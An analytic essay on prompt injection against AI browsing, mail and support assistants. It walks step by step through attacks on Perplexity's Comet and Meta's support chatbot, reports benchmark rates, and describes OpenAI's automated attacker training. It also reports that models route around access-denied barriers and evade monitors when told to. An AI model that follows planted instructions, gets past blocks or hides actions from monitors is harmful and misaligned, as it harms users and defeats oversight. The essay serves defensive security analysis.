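The same-origin policy separates websites from one another in the browser. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib (2025) argue that this policy becomes "effectively useless" when an assistant follows instructions from an untrusted page. They say the same of cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a site allow scripts from chosen other sites to read its data. In their test of Perplexity's Comet browser, a Reddit comment led the assistant to collect a one-time code from the user's Gmail and post it as a reply. Both work at Brave, a browser company that was developing its own browsing assistant.

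The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but the assistant is part of the browser and acts with the user's privileges on every site where the user is logged in. It can read a comment on Reddit and then open Gmail, just as the user could by switching tabs. The browser doesn't block this because no script crosses from one site to another. A person would probably not follow instructions in the comment, and the web's designers could rely on that when they let users move freely between sites.

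"Useless" is accurate for attacks that go through the assistant. The policy still stops the stranger's scripts from reading Ines's mail directly, so the stranger has to mislead the assistant. Perplexity's first fix, two days after Brave's report, was incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, but after publishing their post, Chaikin and Sahib found that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack.

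Among other measures, they recommend separating assisted browsing from ordinary browsing, and they ask why an assistant that summarises Reddit discussions should be able to open the user's email. A browser could restore part of the old boundary between sites by starting each task with no logged-in sites and adding only those the task needs. The assistant could then summarise a Reddit thread without access to Gmail, but comparing a Reddit recommendation with a receipt in Gmail would require both sites and remove the boundary between them for that task.

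### A model with the wrong key

Sources disagree about whether capabilities would work for assistants as Hardy expected them to work for the compiler. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026), which presents a framework called Skillware, states that replacing ambient authority with capabilities and least privilege eliminates the confused deputy. The Record, a news site, wrote in its report on David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. Older research on capabilities suggests that each source is right about some attacks.

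Miller and colleagues wrote that removing ambient authority helps programmers avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee that they will. If a program holds several keys and tries each one until one works, it can be tricked about as easily as before. To prevent this, it has to keep track of what each key is for. Programmers can write a compiler that always uses one key for statistics and another for debugging output, but a language model chooses its next call from all the text it has read, including any arguments for using a different key.

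*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) defines a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected item, either nothing the attacker does changes the item's final value, or the attacker could have written that value directly, or both. The paper proves that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker gives the deputy a reference to the target, as in Hardy's story. Capabilities do not stop attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how it is used.

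One of their examples is a privileged program that writes 41 to a protected location if a certain switch is on and 42 if it is off. An attacker who can set the switch but cannot write to the location still decides which number ends up there, without naming the location or supplying a number. A language model with a forwarding tool is a far more complicated version of this program. The stranger has no capability to give the assistant and doesn't need one, because the assistant already holds Ines's. The stranger's email only has to affect whether the assistant uses that capability and which address it forwards to.

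Rajani and colleagues did find conditions under which capabilities prevent every attack. Essentially, privileged code must never hold a capability for anything the attacker wants to change, unless the designers have deliberately exempted that code. They conceded that this would make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. It would also make a mail assistant useless, because the assistant has to hold the right to send mail.

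Their alternative is to track where values come from. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it and refuses to write a value with an untrusted label to a protected place. The full version also counts indirect influence, such as the switch in the example, and prevents all the attacks in their model. But any word a model reads may affect anything it writes later, so full tracking would block Ines's paper order along with the forwarding rule. Lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing would also block both. Rajani and colleagues allow exemptions for influence that the designers intend, as when a longer program legitimately increases the user's bill for compiling it, but someone has to decide on each exemption in advance.

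### The advocates' reply

Advocates of capabilities can answer that the model should never hold all of Ines's keys. In the 2026 thread, Rice described the remedy as preventing deputies from using authority on behalf of others, so that each user's action brings its own authority. For the paper order, the assistant would hold only a capability to search the shop's receipts and the narrowed macaroon for one box of paper. Skillware's claim holds against the stranger's email, because neither would let the assistant create a forwarding rule.

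This resembles the advice from supporters of containment to remove tools that a task does not need. Karp insists that the ideas differ and that least privilege has nothing to do with confused deputies. In Hardy's example, a compiler with permission to write only to the statistics file could still have overwritten the statistics. But least privilege would have saved the billing records. For Ines, limiting the assistant's rights is valuable even if it can still be confused into misusing the rights it keeps.

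In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) warns against letting the model choose the set. The paper found that three common agent toolkits don't check the values in each call by default. If software offers a refund tool and accepts any well-formed amount and destination, the model is in effect authorizing its own refunds. (The "capability gates" of the title are lists of available tools, a looser use of "capability" than Hardy's.) Letting the model set its own limits would be no safer, because the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the limits. Mellafe Zuvic therefore wants the operator to set every limit, without using model output at any stage.

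That rule is stricter than it needs to be to defend against a stranger's email. A separate model could read only Ines's request, before anything from outside arrives, and propose a set of capabilities. It might misunderstand her, but the stranger couldn't influence it. Mellafe Zuvic also wants protection from models that were tampered with during training, which a separate model would not provide. The strict rule is a small burden for a payment system with a fixed list of approved accounts, but for a mailbox whose owner may ask for anything, it would mean anticipating every kind of request.

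Newer designs attach more conditions to each capability. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds rules for who may hold it, what it may be used for, where data may go and how to revoke it once the holder has passed it on. These conditions can catch an assistant that sends data to a permitted destination after its permission has lapsed, but they may not catch one that uses a current permission badly. Stay made a related point about Karp's puzzle, that if Alice also cares about what goes into her files, the capability has to check the contents as well as name the file.

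Suppose Ines asks her assistant to answer questions from her suppliers. It needs to read and reply to their messages, and the provider can limit its replies to addresses she has approved. One supplier asks what a competitor quoted for the same job. The competitor's quote is in her mailbox, and the supplier's address is on the approved list. The provider could mark quotes as confidential and block them from leaving, and *DelegateGuard* treats such labels as a complement to capabilities. If nobody has marked the quote, every capability involved permits the reply, and only the model's judgement keeps the price out of it.

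## The case for making the assistant itself harder to mislead

The supplier who asks for a competitor's quote has not broken any rule written by Ines's provider. A good secretary would still refuse, knowing what the quote is, who is asking and what Ines would want. In the mailbox, only the model processes all of this information. Some developers therefore want to rely mainly on the model to refuse such requests, with filters and monitors to catch what it misses.

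A rule outside the model usually checks only the finished call. If it is strict enough to stop the quote, it will also stop many replies that Ines wants, and a looser rule lets through misuse that looks like ordinary work, which attackers can deliberately imitate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 entrants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. All the models proved vulnerable, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026).

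In some browsers, the model's resistance to prompt injection is already the main barrier between sites. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) counts four such browsers among the seven that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested. A model that ignored injections would restore the separation between sites without removing the agent's access to any of them.

Better training also helps when there is no attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests in realistic mail, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. Written instructions about when to ask the user for approval reduced Sol's rate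 to 8.0%, which was still higher than Astra's rate without them.

Outside controls also work better when the model doesn't look for ways around them. In another set of tests, OpenAI had agents run into a barrier such as an access-denied message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to find another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. But if Ines's provider refused a forwarding rule, an assistant that behaved the same way might forward the messages one by one.

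### Training, filters and monitors

Developers train a model to resist injection by attacking it and teaching it to ignore the attacks that worked. OpenAI described its method for the Atlas browser agent in December 2025:

1. A second language model, the attacker, writes a candidate injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders.
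3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success, so it improves with practice.
5. OpenAI trains the browser agent against the attacks that still work, so that it learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's task.

In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted by OpenAI's own attacker led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI hopes that its access to the agent's reasoning and its greater computing power will keep it ahead of outsiders, but these advantages help only against the kinds of attack that its own attacker discovers.

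A filter is meant to catch malicious text before the agent reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. One attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, read like a routine request from a colleague and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares detecting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The model has more of that context than a filter that sees only the email, because it also has the user's request.

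Monitors check what the agent does afterwards. OpenAI now runs one on all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, but it found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports weak evidence that the model underlying both may be harder to monitor. Neither company found its model hiding an injection from a monitor without being asked, but an attacker can ask the model to hide it, as the entrants in the competition did.

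### What the tests measured

Three tests compare the same two OpenAI models. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, plants attacks in office tasks. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, tested the models on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the earlier model's rate on that test.

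| Test of indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, average success rate | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks, attack success rate | 33.3% | 7.6% |

Astra did much better than Sol on every test, and the gain on OpenAI's own test was about eighteenfold. That test probably overstates Astra's resistance, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra. Gray Swan collected its attacks months before Astra's release, so its results are better evidence of how Astra handles known methods than of how it would handle an attacker who had studied it. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures measure success in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

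Models from different companies vary far more. Among the 22 that PromptArmor tested, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest failure rate, at 2.4% of attacks, and xAI's Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 91.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 failed on 10.0%. Grok 4.7 improved to 33.3%, but later versions are not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on 50.0% of attacks, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3.

Cheaper models were also misled more often in tests of 27 models cited by Mellafe Zuvic, whose audit of agent toolkits found no default check on the values in a call. The tests measured how often a model attempted an unauthorized call or produced a planted marker that proved it had followed the injection. The 12 cheaper models did so in an average of 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagships in 18.9%, with high outliers in both groups and no confidence interval for the difference. The tools ran in a sandbox that blocked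 real effects, so these rates count attempts rather than breaches. Mellafe Zuvic infers from the economics that platforms answering millions of routine requests have a reason to choose cheaper models, but does not know which models they run.

The wording of an attack can change the result as much as the choice of model. In the same paper, Mistral Large attempted the unauthorized action in 2.7% of trials when the injection was a plain demand, and in 45.9% when it was worded to make the action seem necessary for the user's task. A test that used only plain demands would have made this model look nearly safe. Similarly, GLM-5.2 failed in 8.7% of trials in the sweep but on 39.0% of PromptArmor's attacks. A platform therefore can't use a published rate to estimate its own risk unless its tools, tasks and likely attackers resemble those in the test.

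### What retries do to a low rate

Even an accurate rate of 1% may be too high if the attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred. At the 0.21% that OpenAI measured for Astra, it is 19% after a hundred tries and 88% after a thousand. Sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing, and one success may be enough to take over an account.

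Real attempts are not independent, however. Figures for two older Claude models show the difference. Those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, which was working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, come from VentureBeat.

| Model | One try | Repeated tries, measured | If tries were independent |
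|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% |

The measured rates rise more slowly because some situations are harder to attack than others. Suppose one kind of task in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who repeats the attack a hundred times on one randomly chosen task still has only a 1% chance. In general, if $p$ varies between tasks, with average $\bar p$, and tries on the same task are independent, then

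$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

In that case, the simple formula gives an upper limit. But it can underestimate the risk when an attacker learns from each failure, because $p$ then rises over later attempts. Someone typing into a support chat can learn this way because they see every reply, while a stranger who emails Ines's assistant may never find out why a message failed.

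Dependence also matters when one message goes to many people. At a rate of 0.21%, a message that reached a million assistants would succeed about 2,100 times on average. If the assistants all run the same model and tend to react alike, the actual number could be close to zero or far above 2,100. A provider therefore can't count on a small, steady flow of cases to help it notice the problem early.

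How easily an assistant is misled also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. Through the graphical interface, added safeguards lowered the attackers' success rate after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%. An assistant that clicks through websites in Ines's browser is closer to the second setup. Newer models would probably do better there, but good results in coding would not establish that they do.

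### What the developers expect

OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that deterministic guarantees are challenging. It said it aims to make attacks more difficult and costly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that most known attempts to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. This supports the case for training, though the known attempts don't include any successful attacks that nobody noticed.

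In the same post, OpenAI concludes that developers must also limit what a misled agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who may give refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise lies, expects some to work anyway, and uses software to cap the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar backstop, which checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party and, if so, blocks the transfer or asks the user whether to allow it. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one is not always feasible or affordable.

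Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. The company's published figures for repeated attempts on earlier models show that attacks still succeed. According to VentureBeat, Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models by June 2026, so PromptArmor's low figures for Gemini 4 can't be compared with a series of Google's own results.

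Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes several ways the testers found to make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server. One attack worked only while its text contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the fraud. Developers could hardly have predicted that weakness. The firm advises them not to assume that training or filters will stop a determined attacker, and it also recommends least privilege.

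### Failures that training cannot reach

A more robust model does not help against a thief who uses a stolen token directly, or against a missing check in ordinary code, which Meta blamed for the Instagram incident.

Training also cannot give a support assistant information it doesn't have. Someone who has lost a phone and someone pretending to have lost it can type the same words, and the model cannot tell from the words alone which of them owns the account. The model may also be too trusting, and it can become easier to persuade in a chat even as it gets better at ignoring instructions hidden in an email. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, its most robust model on the injection benchmark, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

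## Can the assistant reset or read the second factor?

Someone who persuades a support assistant to reset another person's password still has to log in. Two-factor authentication can block that login unless the assistant can also turn off the second factor or read the code. Cases from Instagram, Twitter and the Comet browser differ on these points and in their outcomes.

### How second factors perform against ordinary attacks

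Second factors work very well against attackers who have only a password. Google's 2019 post *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* gives the share of attacks that failed when Google asked for extra proof of identity at a suspicious login.

| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
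| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Microsoft researchers found a similar effect on business accounts. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues estimated that multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two or more proofs to log in, cut the risk of a takeover by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% where the password had already leaked.

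Both studies predate assistants with power over accounts. The attackers came through the login page, and none could first ask software inside the platform to change the account. The percentages therefore apply to attacks that use a misled assistant only when the attacker still has to get past the login page.

### The Instagram password resets

In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5, 2026, Meta described the recovery tool that the attackers used, called High Touch Support. A reset should have gone as follows:

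1. A person who cannot log in asks the tool for help with an account.
2. The person asks for a password-reset link and gives an email address.
3. The system compares this address with the one on the account and rejects the request if they differ.
4. If they match, the system emails the link, and the owner chooses a new password.
5. The owner logs in, using the second factor if the account has one.

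A bug in a separate piece of code kept the system from making the comparison properly. The system emailed reset links to addresses that had never been on the accounts, and strangers used the links to choose new passwords. They could then log in only to accounts with no second factor.

The attackers got past two other checks that looked like proof of identity, one based on location and the other on a one-time code. In the video that Krebs on Security (2026) described, they used a VPN to appear to be in or near the owner's home town. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connects this trick to Meta's claim, the previous December, that its systems had become better at recognising familiar devices and locations. In a message reproduced in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, an attacker asked the assistant to link a new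 email address to the account and promised to send back the code. The assistant sent the code to that new address, so repeating it proved only control of the new address.

The recovery tool replaced the password and changed nothing else about the login. It had no part in the second-factor check, so the bug affected only the password. Supporters of containment want this kind of independence between barriers.

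Meta found the problem on May 31 and disabled the tool the same day. It cancelled the outstanding reset links and required new authentication on every account the attackers might have entered. Meta told the Maine Attorney General that the breach began on April 17, but Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

The total of 20,225 people, about 450 a day, probably covers the whole world. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but the state figures make that unlikely. Meta counted 30 people in Maine, which has about 1.4 million residents, and 37 in Nebraska, which has about 2 million. At that combined rate of roughly 20 per million, the whole country would have about 6,700. This estimate is rough because the attackers preferred famous accounts and short usernames,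 whose owners may be concentrated in other states, but it would have to be too low by a factor of three for all 20,225 people to be in the United States.

### Reports that protected accounts fell too

Meta and the attackers agree that the second factor worked. According to Krebs on Security, the people who released the video said their method had failed on every account with MFA. They were advertising the method and had no obvious reason to understate what it could do, so their statement is stronger evidence than Meta's, which also helped limit the company's embarrassment.

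Early news reports disagreed about whether the attackers got past two-factor authentication. Tangermann wrote on June 1 that changing the email address let them complete it. Engadget corrected its own article on June 10 to say that the attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with a second factor but had not taken them over. The one-time code in the video may have caused the confusion. It looked like a second factor, but the assistant used it for account recovery, and logging in would still have required the real second factor.

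The strongest contrary report comes from Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta researcher. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays her claim that somebody hacked a secondary account with a valuable four-letter username, even though it had two-factor authentication. This happened after Meta had announced that the problem was fixed.

Wong also reported that the password on a main account had changed and the old one no longer worked. This is consistent with a second factor having kept the stranger out, because a reset replaces the owner's password whether or not the stranger can then log in. An owner with a second factor may therefore still be locked out for a while. Meta may also have made some of the changes itself, since its spokesman Andy Stone said that people might receive reset notifications after the company had secured the affected accounts.

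The secondary account is harder to explain because no public report establishes how the attacker got in. The attacker may have used a route that had nothing to do with the assistant. Users of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat and left the underlying interface reachable. Meta said in its letter that it took the faulty code out of service, which contradicts their claim. this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* also mentions reports of continuing hacks. But even if the Telegram users were right, an open interface would explain more password resets, not how anyone passed the second factor.

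Meta's count cannot show whether the assistant could reset or read a second factor, because it excludes every account that had one. It covers accounts with no second factor whose password the tool had reset and which an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the count an upper limit because the owners themselves may have entered some of these accounts.

To measure how often the second factor held, Meta would have to count the password resets on protected accounts and the logins that followed. The published total of 20,225 doesn't show this rate, because it would be the same in both of the following cases. If attackers had reset the passwords of 10,000 protected accounts and got into ten, the second factor would have held in 99.9% of cases. If they had reset only 50 and got into ten, it would have held in 80%.

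The second factor most likely stopped this method, since the people using the method said so. Whether it would have stopped more determined attackers is much less certain. Thousands of unprotected accounts were available, so few attackers had any reason to ask the assistant to remove the second factor as well. Meta did not say in its letter whether the tool could have done that.

### Support tools that could switch it off

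Twitter's support staff could apparently reset or read a user's second factor. On July 15, 2020, attackers posted bitcoin scams from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others, and collected about $117,000 within a day. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* explains that the attackers had manipulated a few employees and used their credentials to reach tools reserved for the support teams. They targeted 130 accounts, and on 45 of them they reset the password, logged in and sent tweets.

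The employees had second factors too. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Twitter Investigation Report* (2020) describes how the attackers got past them. The attackers phoned employees, posing as Twitter's IT department, and sent them to a fake login page. When an employee entered a password there, the attackers immediately typed it into the real page, which sent the employee a login prompt. Some employees approved the prompt.

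What the tools could do to a user's second factor is known mainly from one victim, a security researcher who goes by Lucky225 and controlled the account @6. Lucky225 had turned off texted codes and used an authenticator app. In the account that Lucky225 gave to Krebs on Security (2020), the attackers proceeded as follows:

1. They used the staff tool to put their own email address on the account. The tool sent the owner no notification.
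2. They switched off two-factor authentication.
3. They requested a password reset, and Twitter sent the confirmation code to their address.
4. They chose a new password and logged in.

Twitter also sent the code to Lucky225's phone number, which is how the owner noticed. SecurityWeek describes a similar sequence, but it relies on a post by the same person, so it isn't independent confirmation. Lucky225 was inferring what the tool could do from the outside. The order of events fits what Twitter disclosed, but Twitter's figure of 45 accounts doesn't separate those with a second factor from those without.

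If Lucky225 is right, someone with the platform's authority removed the need for a code from the authenticator app, and nobody guessed, stole or relayed one. A hardware key would have failed in the same way, even though hardware keys blocked every attack in Google's study.

In the days before the attack, a user of a forum for account thieves offered to change the email address on any Twitter account for $250. The same user charged $2,000 to $3,000 for direct access.

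A support assistant with the same tools would be easier to reach than Twitter's staff were. The attackers had to deceive employees by phone and get through the company's login before they could access an account, whereas a platform offers its assistant to anyone who opens the support chat. After the Instagram incident, Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are just as eager to help as human support staff and just as open to persuasion. He expected many more attacks of this kind.

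### A login code in an open mailbox

An assistant that cannot change any security setting may still be able to read the code. The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated in August 2025 worked this way:

1. The user opens a Reddit thread and clicks the button that summarises the page. One comment contains hidden instructions.
2. The assistant follows them to the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
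3. It opens Perplexity's login page at a web address with an extra dot after ".ai". The browser treats this as a different site, where the user is not logged in, so the assistant can start a new login.
4. Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
5. The assistant opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
6. It posts the email address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker reads the reply and logs in as the user.

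The user did nothing after the first click. The assistant got Perplexity to send the code and then collected it, so the attacker didn't need to wait for the user to log in.

The attacker needed only the email address and the code, which means that the code was the account's sole proof of identity and not a second one. Adding a password would not have helped much, because a mailbox that receives login codes usually receives password-reset links as well. Ines's shop has this weakness. It asks for a password and an emailed code, and a stranger who has misled her mail assistant could get both:

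1. The stranger enters Ines's email address in the shop's "forgot password" form, which anyone can do.
2. The shop emails a reset link to her mailbox, and the assistant forwards it.
3. The stranger chooses a new password and tries to log in.
4. The shop emails a code to the mailbox, and the assistant forwards that too.

If the assistant had already added a forwarding rule, it would not have to do anything else. The code from the app on Ines's phone protects the mailbox, but it would not be needed because she has already logged in. Following NIST's ban on sending second-factor codes by email would have prevented this takeover. The stranger could still have reset the password, but the login page would have stopped them, as on Instagram.

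### A password vault that was already unlocked

*PerplexedBrowser*, by researchers at the security company Zenity, describes two attacks on a more valuable target in the same browser, the user's account with 1Password, a password manager that has a Comet extension. The researchers disclosed the flaw to Perplexity and 1Password in November 2025. Once the user had unlocked the extension, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically logged the browser in to 1Password's website.

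Both attacks began with a calendar invitation that had instructions hidden far down in its description. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, the assistant opened the 1Password website in the background. In the simpler attack, it searched for an entry and revealed the password. It then opened a web address on the attacker's server with the username and password in the address itself, which the browser treated as an ordinary page load.

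In the other attack, the assistant took over the vault. It went to the account settings, let the extension fill in the current 1Password password, and changed it to one the attacker had chosen. The website then offered the user an emergency document containing the Secret Key, a random string that 1Password requires along with the password when someone signs in on a new device. The key is meant to stop a thief who has only the password, but the assistant could read it in the document and sent it to the attacker with the user's email address.

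Zenity Labs concluded that MFA would have stopped the attacker from logging in with these details. The Secret Key and an MFA code are both extra proofs, but the website would display the Secret Key to a logged-in user and not a code from an app on the user's phone. The conclusion also depends on the assistant being unable to switch off MFA from the settings it had used to change the password.

MFA would have done nothing against the simpler attack. The user had already logged in, and the assistant copied the entry from the open vault without needing to log in anywhere else. (1Password has since added optional settings that make its extension ask the user before it fills in a password.)

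An attacker who copies a password may still need a second factor, depending on the account. If Ines kept her mailbox password in such a vault, a thief who copied it would still need the code from her phone. But people also store recovery codes in their vaults, as Zenity Labs points out, and some password managers, including 1Password, can generate the one-time codes themselves. An assistant with access to an entry that does this can get both the password and the code. Keeping the code generator on a separate phone is less convenient, but it prevents one misled assistant from getting both.

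### When a second factor still helps

These cases suggest that a second factor limits the damage from a misled assistant if the assistant can neither change nor see it, and that it protects only against harm that requires a new login.

| Case | Could the assistant or tool change the factor? | Could it see the proof? | Did the attacker need a new login? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, accounts with a second factor | No sign that it did | No | Yes | Attackers stopped, apart from Wong's unexplained report |
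| Twitter, the account @6 | Yes, on the victim's account | No need | Yes | Account taken |
| Comet, Perplexity account | No need | Yes | Yes | Account taken |
| Comet, 1Password account with MFA | Assumed not | No | Yes | Login would fail |
| Comet, entries in an unlocked vault | No need | No need | No | Entries copied |

The table covers two real incidents and two demonstrations, so it cannot show how often each outcome occurs. The rule rests more on the mechanism, which is the same in each case. The login page compares what it receives with what the service has on record. An attacker can pass this check by obtaining the right proof or altering the record, and an attacker already inside the account can skip the login page.

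Changing the second factor includes more than turning it off. An assistant that can replace the phone number on an account can redirect texted codes. One that can add a second authenticator app can add a stranger's. One that can edit the recovery address can often use the new address to get the whole login reset.

The assistant in Ines's mailbox fails this part of the rule. It cannot see the code on her phone, but a stranger could trick it into replacing her authenticator app with the stranger's own, then log in from anywhere. Her second factor protects the mailbox only if the provider prevents the assistant from making such changes or requires a code from the existing app first.

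An attacker can choose the easiest way in, so strengthening one route does not help if another stays weak. Let $p_{\text{login}}$, $p_{\text{recovery}}$ and $p_{\text{settings}}$ be the chances that an attacker who already has the password gets in through the login page, through account recovery or by having an assistant alter the settings. The chance of getting in at all is then at least the largest of them:

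$$p_{\text{account}} \ge \max(p_{\text{login}},\ p_{\text{recovery}},\ p_{\text{settings}})$$

In Google's study, 24% of targeted attacks got past a texted code and none got past a hardware key. Suppose a platform moves all its users from texted codes to hardware keys, lowering $p_{\text{login}}$ from 0.24 to about zero. If its support assistant removes the key for one in ten impostors who claim to have lost it, an attacker still has at least a 10% chance of getting past the second factor, and can probably try again the next day with a more convincing story.

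A second factor applies only to new logins, so it misses much of what a mail assistant does. Ines's assistant works in a session that is already open and places orders with a token, so even a perfect second factor would not limit its tools. But a second factor can keep a single harmful call from giving the stranger lasting control of the account from their own computer.

### Texted codes, emailed codes, apps and passkeys

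People usually rank second factors by how well they resist phishing and theft. An assistant changes that ranking somewhat, because it also matters whether each proof appears where the assistant can read it. The comparison below assumes that the assistant cannot edit security settings.

| Second factor | Can an assistant that reads mail see it? | Can an assistant in the browser see it? | What could a stranger do with what it saw? |
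|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Yes | Yes, if the mailbox is open | Log in until the code expires |
| Texted code | Only if texts also go to the mailbox | Only if texts appear in a browser tab | Log in until the code expires |
| Code from an app on a phone | No | Not the code, but sometimes the secret behind it | Log in once with a code, or indefinitely with the secret |
| Passkey | No | Not the private key | Nothing from another computer |

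*Emailed codes* are the worst choice for anyone whose assistant reads their mail. They may be adequate for an account whose owner uses no assistant, but the service sending the code can't check whether the owner uses one. The shop chose to email its codes before Ines's mail provider gave her an assistant. The provider didn't need the shop's approval to do this, even though it removed the protection the codes gave her.

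*Texted codes* go to a phone, where an assistant running in a mailbox or desktop browser can't read them. That protection is lost when people read their texts on the computer. Lucky225 received Twitter's reset code through Google Voice, a phone service whose messages also appear on a web page, and an assistant in that browser could have read it there. An outsider can also take over the phone number. Krebs on Security explained in 2020 that in SIM swapping, criminals bribe, hack or coerce phone company employees to get access to a victim's accounts. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, lost control of his number this way in 2019. The phone company can also change the factor, so if it hands its customer support to an assistant, that assistant will need the same restrictions.

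Even so, Krebs on Security judged that codes sent by text message would probably have blocked the Instagram attack. The attackers could not read the victims' texts and did not get the victims' phone numbers changed, so any second factor that the assistant could not reset or read would have stopped them.

*Authenticator apps* compute their codes on the phone, and nobody sends anything. When the user sets up the app, the service gives it a secret $K$. The app and the service then compute the same code from the current time $t$, in seconds:

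$$\text{code} = \mathrm{Trunc}\big(\mathrm{HMAC}(K, \lfloor t/30 \rfloor)\big) \bmod 10^6$$

HMAC is the digest function that macaroons use, and Trunc turns part of the digest into a number. The code changes every 30 seconds, so a stranger who learns one has to use it almost at once, but one who learns $K$ can compute every later code. Services typically show $K$ as a QR code or text on the set-up page, which an assistant in the browser can read. Many services also keep a page of backup codes for people who lose their phones. If a logged-in user can open either page without entering a fresh code, the assistant can too, and the app then protects the account no better than email does.

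*Passkeys* give the assistant the least to copy. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys made for one website, using the same WebAuthn standard as hardware keys. The private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager and signs a fresh random value at each login. The website receives the signature, which works only for that login, and the assistant never sees the key as text. The owner normally has to approve each use with a fingerprint or a PIN. If a password manager allows the passkey to be used without this approval, an assistant in the browser might be able to log in to further sites by itself, but it still could not give the stranger a way to log in from elsewhere.

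Whether a support tool can switch off the second factor depends on what the platform has built, regardless of which factor the user chooses. Buying a hardware key doesn't change this, and users can't easily find out what the tool can do. Krebs on Security's advice to use a passkey or a security key is sound against phishing and against assistants that read mail, but only the platform's engineers can protect users against a support assistant with powers like those of Twitter's staff.

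### Recovering an account without the second factor

People lose their phones, so platforms cannot forbid every change to a second factor. Some procedure has to let the owner back in without the code, and an impostor can start the same procedure. To address this, NIST's 2025 guidelines call for more proof during recovery for accounts that need more proof at login.

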